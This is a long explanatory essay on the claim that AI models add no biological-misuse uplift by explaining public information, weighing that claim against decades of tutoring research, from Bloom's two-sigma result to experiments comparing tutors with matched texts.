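# Tutoring, textbooks and the claim that AI adds nothing by explaining public information

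## The claim that repackaged information adds nothing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, biologists, AI companies and governments have argued about whether these models make it easier for people with little training to misuse biology. According to the repackaging claim, one of the oldest arguments that they do not, a model only restates what textbooks, journals and websites already contain, so anyone it helps could have looked the material up.

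The usual reply is that the model is like a tutor, who also teaches what is already in the book, and that tutored students still learn more. Whether this reply works is largely a question for education research, which has measured the effects of tutoring for decades and has recently begun to measure those of AI tutors.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the repackaging claim looks like this:

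1. What the model tells a user is already public.
2. A person with access to public information gains no ability from having it integrated.
3. Therefore the model gives no uplift.

Integration here means selecting, combining, ordering and explaining existing information to answer one person's question. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise use.

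Premise 1 does not establish the conclusion by itself, though people often write as if it did. For example, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), held that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon because they offered nothing "beyond what is already available on the internet". The paper granted that a model could help amateurs collect and synthesize biological information quickly, and that a bad actor might benefit. It also gave a separate reason for limited concern, which was that a model cannot provide hands-on laboratory training. But it gave no reason for inferring "little added risk" from "nothing new". That inference needs support, because textbooks mostly repackage journal articles and students still gain from them.

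Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both premises in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes in response to the first, "It was never true that Google could give you all the necessary information." Anyone can download a genome, he says, but certain steps and a great deal of practical know-how cannot be found by searching. On the second, he worries that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process and help whenever something went wrong, much as "tech support might help a non-technical person" with a computer.

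Research on tutoring can help settle only the second of these disputes. In a tutoring study, the material is already in the textbook, so premise 1 holds by design, and the researchers measure what the tutor adds. If the tutored students do better, then integrating old information raised their ability, and premise 2 is false for that case. If Amodei is right that models also supply things no search would find, the repackaging claim fails for a different reason, which tutoring studies can't test.

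### The exchange of 2023

1a3orn, an anonymous technology and science blogger, made the fullest version of the skeptical case in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had concluded that some highly capable models are too dangerous to release openly. Apart from AI companies' statements, which gave no data, the only evidence was one experiment without a control group. A number of AI researchers shared the essay, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

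1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim of danger. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that models provide information people "cannot also easily access through other means". Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia explains it too. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people. For atomic bombs the main obstacle is probably refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics books.

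A co-author of another paper that 1a3orn had criticized, from the pandemic-preparedness nonprofit SecureBio, replied in the comments. The commenter conceded that the SecureBio experiment had no comparison group using a search engine, and so could not show that the open models of the day significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the commenter thought the appeal to textbooks missed why people use models. They are "cheap domain experts", already usable as tutors who explain difficult concepts and the design of experiments. The commenter also invited the skeptics to bet that language models would have about zero effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who declined should explain why harmful biology is different.

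1a3orn answered that models might speed up all laboratory work, as spreadsheets do, and that a tutor in weapons would add little to a tutor in general biotechnology. With this answer, 1a3orn more or less concedes that tutoring helps. The remaining objection is about policy, namely that restricting dangerous explanations is futile while explanations of general biotechnology stay available.

A commenter with a molecular biology degree made what is probably the best defense of premise 2, arguing that anyone who can accurately follow a model's increasingly complex instructions could have found the information elsewhere just as easily. If so, nearly everyone who can use the help can also do without it, and integration would make the difference for hardly anyone. In a similar discussion on another forum, a participant replied to such skepticism that material the forum's readers find easy may be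 out of reach for many other people. Both arguments rest on guesses about how much ability varies and what it is needed for. They also lead to different predictions about tutoring. If the first commenter is right, a tutor should add little for anyone who has a good text.

By 2026 the tutoring side's argument had not changed much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, as saying there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get a synthesized answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Götting also suggested that tacit knowledge, the unspoken skill people pick up through practice, may be called tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered pieces of information in mind without years of experience to connect them. If so, some of the know-how that Amodei says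 can't be found on Google is public in fragments, and the disagreement about premise 1 becomes one about premise 2.

### How strong the second premise has to be

Taken literally, premise 2 means that integration never helps. The inference from "already public" to "no uplift" requires this literal reading, and a single sound experiment in which a tutor beats a text with the same content would refute it. Hardly anyone defends it when pressed. 1a3orn's principle includes the word "easily", and the essay allows for "a little inconvenience" in switching to another source. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, hedges more, claiming that much, if not all, of the information is open to "anyone with above average search capabilities", which leaves out about half the population. The article also quotes OpenAI's 2023 assessment of GPT-4,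 which accepted premise 1 but denied premise 2, since it located the risk in "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and in compiling that information so that a non-expert can understand it.

What most of the critics hold is closer to a claim about size, that integration helps too little to matter. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, give it its most careful form. They ask about "marginal risk", the increase over what existing tools already allow, and conclude that access to information through the models then available "does not meaningfully increase the risk" compared with the internet. They did not deduce this from the fact that the information is public. They reviewed the few trials that existed, found no statistically significant uplift in those that compared models with the internet and reported a test, and said plainly that future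 models might differ. Their conclusion therefore depends on its date in a way that the bare argument does not. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several areas. (Company loyalties do not explain the disagreement. Peppin works at Cohere, which also builds language models.)

Other critics accept that integrating information may help a lot, but not with the hard steps. This is the Blocker Principle, and the commission's staff made the same point about hands-on training. Peppin and colleagues stress that information is one early stage in a process that also requires specialist skills, materials and a laboratory. According to the article in the Bulletin, the main barrier is the long trial and error of learning to handle living organisms. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that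 there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history to learn from, which makes it hard to tell whether "knowledge [is] the actual barrier".

1a3orn argues that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty and lack of knowledge 0.1%, a model can remove only the 0.1%. This arithmetic is misleading because a person must get past each obstacle in turn, so the probabilities of getting past them multiply. Suppose someone gets past the knowledge barrier with probability *p* and past the practical barrier with probability *q*, independently. The chance of success is *p* × *q*. If *q* is 1% and a tutor raises *p* from 10% to 20%, the risk doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, though it stays low in absolute terms because the practical step is hard. 1a3orn's conclusion holds in full only if *q* is practically zero for everyone the model might help.

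*q* need not stay fixed either. The SecureBio commenter recalled that newcomers to a laboratory rarely asked how to hold a pipette and more often asked how to check that a step had worked, the kind of question one takes to a senior graduate student. Help with such questions would also raise *q*. Only trials can show whether a model can give that help in practice.

### Measuring the difference

Uplift is a comparison, so measuring it requires a control group that works without the thing being tested. What the result means depends on what that group uses instead. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. In Anthropic's own planning trials, the control group had the internet and the other group had the internet and Claude. In a tutoring study, the control group may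 get a classroom lesson, a textbook or, in the strictest designs, a text that covers the same points as the tutor.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average score with help − average score of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the control group averages 70 on an exam with a standard deviation of 10, and the tutored group averages 73.7, then *d* is 0.37. An effect of one "sigma" means *d* = 1.

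An effect size is easier to picture as a percentile. If a student at the 50th percentile of the control group improves by *d* standard deviations, and scores follow a normal curve, the student's new percentile is the area under the curve to the left of *d*. The values below come from the literature on tutoring, and the largest is the education researcher Benjamin Bloom's "two sigma" result of 1984. The right-hand column applies the same curve to a much harder standard, a score three standard deviations above the control group's average.

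| Effect size (*d*) | New percentile of an average student | Share of the group above the hard standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no help) | 50th | 0.13% |
| 0.37 | 64th | 0.43% |
| 0.79 | 79th | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | 98th | 16% |

An effect of 0.37 moves the average student past 14 classmates in every hundred, which is useful but not dramatic. It also triples the number of people who clear the hard standard, and an effect of 0.79 multiplies that number by ten. Whether an effect is "too little to matter" therefore depends on how hard the standard is. For a rare and difficult feat, the number of people who succeed matters more than the average participant's gain, and a modest shift in the whole group can raise that number a great deal. The calculation assumes that everyone gains equally. If help lifts the weakest and does nothing for the strongest, the figures in the right-hand column barely change.

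Ratios are harder to translate into effect sizes because the result depends on the starting probability. Amodei writes that models may be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in some areas. On the same bell curve, doubling a 2% chance to 4% takes a shift of about 0.30 standard deviations, while doubling a 30% chance to 60% takes about 0.78.

A trial can also miss a real effect. With 100 people split evenly between two groups, a true effect of 0.37 standard deviations would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance slightly more than half the time. The two internet-controlled trials for which Peppin and colleagues could give a sample size had 45 and 100 participants. At that scale, a finding of "no significant uplift" is compatible with either no effect or one large enough that most schools would welcome it.

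### What the tutoring reply needs

An answer to the repackaging claim must at least show that tutoring beats text when the content is the same. Many famous studies compare tutoring with ordinary classes, and the tutored students may have had more time, practice or material. If extra material produced their advantage, the result would not refute premise 2, because the skeptic never denied that more information helps.

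An AI model also has to be able to do what tutors do. Besides explaining, tutors notice mistakes, decide what to practice next, and keep discouraged students working. If the benefit of tutoring comes mainly from these other tasks, a program that explains very well on request might provide little of it.

The gain then has to carry over to the tasks in question. Education researchers mostly score work done on paper or at a computer, and they often test students without the tutor because schools want students who can manage alone. The disputed cases in biology include hands-on laboratory work, where a better test score may be worth very little. They also include work where the model stays available throughout, so it hardly matters whether the user has learned anything.

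## How much one-to-one tutoring raises test scores

The best-known estimate of the effect of tutoring comes from Benjamin Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984). Bloom reported that the average student with a tutor scored about two standard deviations, or two sigma, above the average student in an ordinary class, and therefore above 98% of that class. He thought tutoring was too expensive for most societies, so the "problem" in his title was to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well.

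Few researchers now expect an effect that large. The average across a few hundred later experiments is about 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect in a recent large trial in American schools was less than 0.1. These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tests, amounts of tutoring and comparison groups.

### The experiments behind two sigma

Bloom took his figure from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Between them they ran the same experiment on four groups of children from the fourth, fifth and eighth grades, randomly assigning each child to one of three kinds of teaching. Some joined a conventional class of about 30. Others joined a class of the same size, usually with the same teacher, that used mastery learning, in which students take a quiz at the end of each unit, get help with whatever they missed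 and take a second quiz. The rest had a tutor, either alone or with one or two other students, and went through the same cycle of quizzes and corrections. The teaching took 11 class periods over three weeks. The younger children learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, topics Anania and Burke chose because the students knew nothing about them.

Paul von Hippel, a public policy professor at the University of Texas, read both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). He expected little from 40-year-old student work that nobody had replicated, but found small, well-designed experiments. The tutored students outscored the conventional class by two standard deviations on the final test.

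Von Hippel was more critical of the Bloom essay that made the result famous. Its widely reproduced chart of three bell curves is a freehand illustration, not fitted to any data. Its table of teaching methods puts tutoring at the top, with an effect of 2.00. Bloom adapted that table from one by the education researcher Herbert Walberg, who had put the effect of tutoring at 0.40. Bloom kept Walberg's 0.40 but moved it down the table and relabeled it "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring".

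The tutored students also got several things besides a tutor, and the most important was probably the second quiz. Every student took a quiz at the end of each unit. If a tutored student scored below 80% in Anania's experiment, or below 90% in Burke's, the tutor went over the mistakes and gave another quiz with new questions, and then another if necessary. The conventional class took only the first quiz. Anania's tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. These gains contradict Bloom's view that the corrections and retests made little difference because "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". According to Burke, they also took about an hour a week, a substantial addition to three or four class periods.

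The tutors were undergraduates trained to summarize often, go step by step, give plenty of examples, ask leading questions and praise progress. Neither Anania nor Burke trained any of the classroom teachers in this way.

### Splitting the two sigmas

Because the experiments had three groups, it is possible to work out roughly how much of the effect came from the quizzes. Von Hippel does the subtraction like this:

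- Mastery learning, with feedback and retests but no tutor, raised scores by about 1.1 standard deviations over the conventional class.
- Feedback, retests and a tutor together raised them by about 2.0.
- The tutor therefore added about 0.9.

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, split the same total into 1.2 and 0.8. Under either split, the tutor accounts for less than half of the total. The larger part came from making students answer questions and fix what they got wrong, which is different from having someone explain the material well. The tutor's share is still very large, since an effect of 0.9 would take an average student to the 82nd percentile.

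The 0.9 is what a tutor adds for students who already get feedback and retests, which is not quite the effect of tutoring alone. Kulik and Fletcher point out that neither experiment included students who had a tutor but no mastery learning. The 0.9 would equal the effect of tutoring alone only if the benefits of tutoring and mastery learning didn't overlap, and they probably do. A tutor can correct a wrong answer on the spot, which is much of what the quizzes were for, so a tutor without the quizzes might have achieved more than 0.9. But the 0.9 also includes whatever the tutors' training contributed, so an untrained tutor might have achieved less.

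Bloom reported that about 90% of the tutored students reached a level that only the top 20% of the conventional class reached. He concluded that a tutor would probably not help that top fifth but would help everyone else a great deal. The correlation between students' earlier aptitude or achievement and their final scores fell from 0.60 in the conventional class to 0.25 with tutoring, partly because the tutored students' scores were bunched together.

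These results are some evidence against a commenter's guess, in the 2023 exchange about AI and biology, that anyone able to follow a model's help could have managed without it. Most of these children could follow a tutor, and similar children did much worse without one. The evidence is limited, because the children studied only three weeks of elementary probability or map-making, and the alternative to a tutor was a class. The best students may have seemed to gain nothing only because a short test on a short unit left them little room to score higher.

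### Later estimates

Most later figures come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments into one average. An important meta-analysis had already come out two years before Bloom's essay. Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik covered 65 studies of tutoring in elementary and secondary schools. Von Hippel gives their average as 0.33, while James Kulik, writing later with Fletcher, gave it as 0.40. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation with 32 tutored students, reached two sigma. According to *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review, the tutors in these studies were schoolchildren, so the average may understate what a skilled adult can do.

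In the same meta-analysis, tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests that the researchers had written for their own studies, but by 0.27 on standardized tests. This difference explains much of the gap between Bloom's result and everyone else's. Anania and Burke used narrow tests, and the 0.9 left over for their tutors is close to the 0.84 average for such tests.

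Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. American policymakers heard more about this estimate than any other when schools reopened after the pandemic. Their 2024 version of the paper, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, found a lower average of 0.29 across 89 trials.

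Nickow and colleagues' review of 96 trials can't show how often full-time tutoring with retests produces a two-sigma effect. They defined tutoring as a supplement to classroom teaching, and they excluded Anania's and Burke's experiments by name because the tutored students did not attend the class at all. Von Hippel notes that none of the 96 trials produced a two-sigma effect, but this result, which people often cite against Bloom, is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

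*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), published in the Review of Educational Research in June 2026, is the largest collection of trials so far. It pooled 265 randomized trials of human tutoring, one-to-one or in groups of up to eight, and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. The expected range for a new program's effect ran from −0.31 to 1.16, so a school that set one up could reasonably expect anything from lower scores to a very large gain. A few individual estimates exceeded two standard deviations, and the highest was 8.06. It's hard to believe that anyone's learning improved that much. The estimate more likely reflects a problem that Kraft and colleagues raise about small studies in general. Researchers often recruit students with similar scores, which makes the standard deviation small, and dividing by a small number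 makes the effect look big.

Kraft and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a large school district should expect, and they found that the average effect fell steeply as programs grew. It was 0.55 for programs that tutored fewer than 100 students, 0.32 for those with 100 to 399, 0.25 for those with 400 to 999 and 0.14 for those with 1,000 or more. When they counted only American programs and standardized tests, the averages for the two largest size groups were 0.21 and 0.16, between a third and a half of the overall average. Only nine of the 265 trials involved 1,000 or more tutored students, so the estimates for programs of that size are imprecise.

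### School programs since the pandemic

Schools have since tested tutoring on a much larger scale. The US government gave public schools $190 billion in pandemic relief. By 2022, states and districts had spent more than $3 billion of it on tutoring, according to one estimate that Kraft and colleagues cite.

The results were mostly poor. Across eight districts that together tutored more than 12,000 students in 2022–23, the average effects were 0.03 in math and 0.07 in reading, neither statistically significant. In England, government researchers estimated that the National Tutoring Programme raised scores by 0.06 in math and 0.03 in English for children in years 3 to 6, and had no effect in years 10 and 11. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect from a statewide program. None of these studies was a randomized trial, so the tutored students may have differed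 from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

That objection does not apply to a trial that the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organization MDRC reported in June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 9,000 students to tutoring during the 2023–24 school year and compared them with about 11,000 others, according to The Hechinger Report. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) puts the effect sizes at 0.06 to 0.09 on standardized tests, or one to two months of learning.

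Later in 2025, researchers at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative reported on two programs in a large urban district, one in reading and one in math, and found no overall gain from either. Schwartz (2025), in *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?*, reports that students completed only about a third of the recommended sessions. Almost half of those who should have had math tutoring never got any, because administrators had not told their teachers that they were in the study.

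The table sets these estimates side by side. The percentile is where an average student from the control group would end up.

| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Effect (*d*) | New percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anania and Burke, in Bloom | Tutor plus retests, narrow test | 2.0 | 98th |
| The tutor's share, in von Hippel | Same experiments, retests subtracted | 0.9 | 82nd |
| Cohen and the Kuliks, in von Hippel | Narrow tests | 0.84 | 80th |
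| Cohen and the Kuliks, in von Hippel | Standardized tests | 0.27 | 61st |
| Kraft and colleagues | All 265 trials | 0.42 | 66th |
| Nickow and colleagues | 96 trials of supplementary tutoring | 0.37 | 64th |
| Nickow and colleagues, revised | 89 trials of supplementary tutoring | 0.29 | 61st |
| Kraft and colleagues | US programs with 1,000 or more students, standardized tests | 0.16 | 56th |
| Chicago and MDRC, in THE Journal | One large US trial, standardized tests | 0.06 to 0.09 | 52nd to 54th |

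### Why the estimates differ so much

The measured effect depends heavily on how broad the test is. A child who has never studied probability can learn most of a three-week unit, and a test on that unit will cover everything they learned. A state math exam covers years of accumulated skill, so the same learning barely raises the score. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Kraft and colleagues found that effects were 0.22 larger on tests written by the researchers than on standardized tests. The gap is larger for mastery learning. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a long review on an independent blog, cites a 1990 meta-analysis that found an effect of about 0.5 on tests written by teachers or experimenters and only 0.08 on standardized tests.

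Education researchers tend to treat the figures from narrow tests as inflated, and for a school's purposes they are. But someone who wants help with one particular task does not need to become better at science in general. A test of the specific thing taught is more relevant to that person, so the relevant figure is closer to 0.84 than to 0.27.

Hours matter too, as two very different programs in Chicago illustrate. Between 2008 and 2012, private companies tutored disadvantaged students in four large districts, including Chicago, for an average of half an hour a week, often several students at a time. Scores rose only in Chicago, by 0.06. Later, some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools brought in Saga Education, whose tutors had 100 hours of training and met two students at a time for 45 minutes every day. Saga's students gained between 0.16 and 0.37 in math, according to an evaluation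 that von Hippel cites. Because the two programs differed in nearly every way, hours can't explain all of the difference in gains.

The Chicago and MDRC researchers also attributed their small effects to too few hours of tutoring. They calculated that each minute had been about as effective as in the older studies. In the Stanford team's math program, scores did rise among students who attended at least half of the planned sessions. This suggests that more tutoring helps but doesn't prove it, since a school that manages to deliver its sessions is probably better run in other ways. In the reading program, extra sessions did not help on average. Every child had to start with the same beginner's lessons, and only the lower-achieving children gained, whereas the math tutors had been free to skip between lessons. Schwartz quotes the lead researcher, Elizabeth Huffaker, as concluding that students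 need both enough time with a tutor and lessons that fit them.

Nashville's results suggest that hours of tutoring don't fully explain how much students gain. The district staffed its program with its own teachers, largely succeeded in getting students to attend, and was tutoring more than 4,000 of them by the spring of 2023. Kraft and a different group of colleagues still found a gain of only 0.09 standard deviations in reading and none in math.

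The effect of tutoring also depends on whether it replaces the class or supplements it. In the 1982 meta-analysis, tutoring was about 50% more effective as a replacement. Anania and Burke's students learned everything from their tutors, whereas most school programs, and all the trials that Nickow and colleagues counted, add some tutoring to a largely unchanged school day.

Tutoring's effect on test scores declines as programs get larger. Kraft and colleagues found that the largest programs planned about 27 hours of tutoring per student, against 39 in programs of 100 to 399 students, and were less likely to tutor students one-to-one. Such differences between programs and studies accounted for roughly 30% of the decline. The researchers offer several explanations for the rest but can't decide between them. Small programs may select the students who stand to gain most, or have unusually good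 leaders, and hiring ten strong tutors is easier than hiring a hundred. Some of the decline may also reflect which results get published. Trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45, against 0.22 for working papers and reports, though the researchers' other checks showed little sign that weak results were being hidden or manipulated.

Finally, students in control groups now get more help. Before the pandemic, students without a tutor often got no extra help. In the Chicago and MDRC trial, more than three-quarters of all the students had access to computer-assisted instruction in math or reading, and many schools had added practice periods for everyone. When the control group gets more help, tutoring will show a smaller effect even if the tutoring is as good as ever.

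### Whether the smaller gains are still large

Tutoring's defenders accept most of this but argue that tutoring should be compared with other ways of raising scores. In Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, Matthew Steinberg, research director of Accelerate, which works to expand tutoring, calls Bloom's claim "a vast overstatement". But he argues that an effect of 0.29 amounts to about four extra months of learning for an elementary school student, and that the alternatives do less. Smaller classes raise scores by 0.13 to 0.20, vacation academies by 0.06 to 0.16, summer school by 0.08 or 0.09, and a longer school day or year by 0.05. An earlier review by Kraft found that most educational interventions have effects of 0.1 or less.

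Steinberg is right about well-run programs, but the average effect of 0.29 comes mostly from such programs. The effects of 0.06 to 0.09 in the recent trial would make tutoring about as effective as summer school. The Chicago and MDRC researchers still call tutoring a district's "best bet" because of how much it achieved per minute. A federal survey cited in the National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* found that 42% of public schools offered intensive tutoring in 2024–25, and 91% of those rated it at least moderately effective. Evaluators have often found almost no effect, so these ratings probably reflect how tutoring feels to the people providing it more than what it does for test scores.

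Failures to deliver tutoring matter less for the dispute about AI than they do for a superintendent, because a district that can't fit tutoring into its timetable has learned very little about whether an hour with a tutor teaches more than an hour without one. But students don't always use tutoring when it is available. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, when schools offered free on-demand tutoring that students had to seek out, most never did, and those who needed it most were often the least likely to try.

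A modest average gain can make rare successes much more common only if the most capable people share in it, and with tutoring they may not. Bloom thought the strongest students gained nothing, and Kraft and colleagues cite several later studies in which tutoring did more for students who started out behind. If that is generally true, tutoring raises the average without producing many more exceptional performers.

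### What the control groups had instead

Nearly all of these experiments test whether tutoring beats what the school already does. Nickow and colleagues included only experiments with a control group that had no tutors, and those students usually stayed in their regular classes. Kraft and colleagues did much the same, and left out programs in which a book or a computer taught students individually with no human tutor. The control students presumably had textbooks, but nobody arranged for the books to cover the same points as the tutors or checked that the students read them.

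This comparison could overstate or understate how much integrating public information adds to ability. Some of the gain may come from extra hours of instruction, which Nickow and colleagues list first among the reasons tutoring might work. But the control students' teacher also integrated public information for them, by selecting it, putting it in order and explaining it to the whole class. The comparison may therefore understate how much a tutor helps someone who would otherwise have only a book.

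Anania and Burke came closer than most researchers to holding the content fixed, because all their students studied the same subject matter. But their control students also had a teacher, and their tutored students had about an extra hour a week. Neither experiment had a group that learned the same material by reading.

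## Tutoring compared with reading the same content

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on college physics in which some students had a tutor and others read a text that covered the same points. Students learned about as much from the text as from a tutor when the text suited their level, but students with a human tutor learned much more than those who read a text that assumed knowledge they lacked.

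### The interaction hypothesis

The experiments tested what VanLehn and colleagues call the interaction hypothesis. It predicts that people who talk in ordinary language with a human or computer tutor learn more than people who get the same content from less interactive instruction, such as a lecture, a demonstration or a text. Because the content is the same, extra facts from the tutor can't explain a difference in learning.

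There are good reasons to expect the hypothesis to be true. Suppose a tutor asks how many chambers the heart has, and the student doesn't know what a chamber is. The tutor finds this out immediately and can explain it, while a book's author never learns that the reader got lost. Questions also keep a student's attention from wandering. VanLehn and colleagues took the hypothesis for granted when they started work in 1999. They mainly wanted to compare two computer tutors and added human tutors and a text as benchmarks, expecting the computer tutors' results to fall between the two.

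Much human tutoring follows a pattern that one of the researchers, Arthur Graesser, had described earlier. The tutor asks a question, the student answers, and the tutor briefly indicates how good the answer was. They then improve the answer together, and the tutor checks that the student understands. Graesser suspected that the benefit came from improving the answer together. So in most of the experiments, all the students got the same questions and wrote a first answer alone. Only the next step differed: some students discussed their answer, while others read.

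### How the researchers matched the content

One of the ten practice problems was about a light car and a heavy truck that collide head-on. Students had to work out which vehicle is subject to the greater force and which one's motion changes more, and explain why. The two forces are equal, by Newton's third law, though many people think the truck hits the car harder. The car's motion changes more because the same force accelerates a smaller mass more, by Newton's second law.

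For every problem, the researchers listed the points that a good answer should contain and the mistakes that students were likely to make. The list for the collision had three points:

- The two vehicles exert equal forces on each other.
- The forces act in opposite directions.
- The same force accelerates a lighter object more than a heavier one.

It also had five misconceptions, such as the belief that a lighter object exerts less force than a heavier one.

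The two computer tutors, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor, were built long before today's language models. They worked through these lists. If a student's answer already contained a point, the program moved on. Otherwise it asked questions to draw the point out, and if that failed, it stated the point. For example, when a student doubted that the car exerted any force on the truck, Why2-Atlas could ask whether the car might dent the truck, and then explain that the car couldn't do so without exerting a force. The human tutors, who all taught university physics, worked from the same lists, with instructions to draw out every point and not to lecture.

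The researchers made the text by turning each question and its correct answer in the Why2-Atlas scripts into a statement. The text for the collision was a series of short lessons. One explained the third law, another the second, and others used the example of punching a brick wall, where a harder punch hurts the hand more. The text was repetitive because each lesson had to make sense without the others. It also dealt with every mistake on the list, including those the reader hadn't made.

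Students in the text group typed an answer, read the lessons, revised their answer and then saw a model answer, but nobody commented on what they had written.

The text matched Why2-Atlas most closely. To check the human tutors, the researchers used a statistical measure of textual similarity, on which identical texts score 1. The text scored 0.85 against Why2-Atlas and 0.66 against the human tutors. The two computer tutors scored 0.69 against each other, so the human tutors' content was about as close to the text as one program's was to the other's. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the measure ignores word order and could easily miss a well-timed extra sentence that cleared up a student's confusion.

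### Students who had already taken physics

In Experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned students who had taken or were taking introductory college physics to a human tutor, one of the two computer tutors or the text. Among the 86 students with usable results, the average score on a multiple-choice test rose from 65% to 77%, and no group gained significantly more than another. After adjustment for starting scores, the text group did slightly better than the others on all five main measures.

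Reading the text also took less time, about an hour, compared with two hours for students with a human tutor and nearly three for those with a computer tutor. The human tutors communicated by typing, and their students spent another two and a half hours waiting for replies.

With about 20 students in each group, the researchers calculated that they had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the average in the large meta-analyses of tutoring. The text group's small lead makes a benefit of that size from tutoring less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

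In Experiment 3, the researchers halved the number of problems in case the tutored students had been getting tired, added essay questions that were less like the practice problems, and tested everyone again a week later. None of the differences between the 32 students who used Why2-AutoTutor and the 30 who used the text was statistically significant, but the tutored students were ahead on 14 of 17 measures. VanLehn and colleagues call this advantage very small and unreliable.

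The tutored students' advantage was certainly unreliable, but on some measures it wasn't so small. On the first multiple-choice test, the adjusted averages were 72% for the tutored students and 66% for the readers, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published standard errors. The tutored students also spent 60 minutes on the problems, compared with 41 for the readers. Together, the two experiments make a very large benefit unlikely for students who already know some physics, but they are too small to exclude a modest one.

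### A textbook that taught nothing

In Experiment 2, the researchers replaced their own text with passages on the same principles from Paul Hewitt's popular textbook *Conceptual Physics*. The students had again taken physics, but this time the text group read without answering practice questions. A third group received no instruction.

Students who used Why2-AutoTutor scored 1.02 standard deviations higher than the textbook readers. Their adjusted average was 73%, while the textbook readers averaged 61%, the same as students who had studied nothing. The readers had spent about 80 minutes with the book over two sessions.

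VanLehn and colleagues suggest three reasons why the textbook failed when their own text had worked so well:

- The textbook readers never had to write or correct an answer, so they may have read less carefully.
- The textbook was less coherent. Software that measures how clearly the parts of a text connect gave it lower scores on all eight of its measures.
- The textbook mainly introduced principles, while the tutor, the matched text and the test were all about applying them to problems. Readers may have spent much of their effort on material that the test did not cover.

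In Experiment 6, one group read a matched text, including the questions and model answers, without writing anything. They learned as much as students who wrote answers, which suggests that the textbook's content and organization were a bigger problem than the lack of writing. But these students were beginners with easier material, so the same might not be true of the more advanced students in Experiment 2. Content also seemed to matter in earlier studies of computer literacy, where AutoTutor's advantage over a textbook shrank when researchers cut the parts of the book that the tutor did not cover.

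### Novices with material above their level

Experiment 4 used the same ten problems and the same text with students who had never taken college physics. The text was too advanced for these students, which can be called a level mismatch. For example, they read that an object has no horizontal acceleration because no net horizontal force acts on it. Readers who remember that force equals mass times acceleration can fill in the missing step, but a novice may not even notice that it is missing.

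The students first read a ten-page introduction for about half an hour. They then worked through the problems with the text, with a human tutor who typed or with a human tutor who spoke to them from behind a partition. This time tutoring made a large difference:

| Group | Students who finished | Score before | Score after | Advantage over text (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 20 | 44% | 57% | – |
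| Typed tutoring | 20 | 46% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Spoken tutoring | 14 | 42% | 73% | 1.64 |

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues first reported this experiment in *When is Reading Just as Effective as One-on-One Interactive Human Tutoring?* (2005). They put the advantage of typed tutoring at 0.65, but the published averages and standard errors fit 0.80 better.

An effect of 1.64 is close to Bloom's two sigma, but there are reasons to be careful with it. It comes from 14 students and one tutor, a retired physics professor who had practiced on pilot students for about 170 hours. Eight of the 42 students who started with the tutor dropped out, while all the readers finished, although the dropouts had started with the same average score as the rest. The scored essay tests compared only typed tutoring with the text and showed no significant difference.

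The students who spoke with the tutor worked for 167 minutes, about twice as long as the readers. VanLehn and colleagues argue that time can't be the whole explanation, because typed tutoring took even longer, at 209 minutes, and taught less. That is a good argument for speaking over typing, but it doesn't show how much the readers would have learned from another 80 minutes of study.

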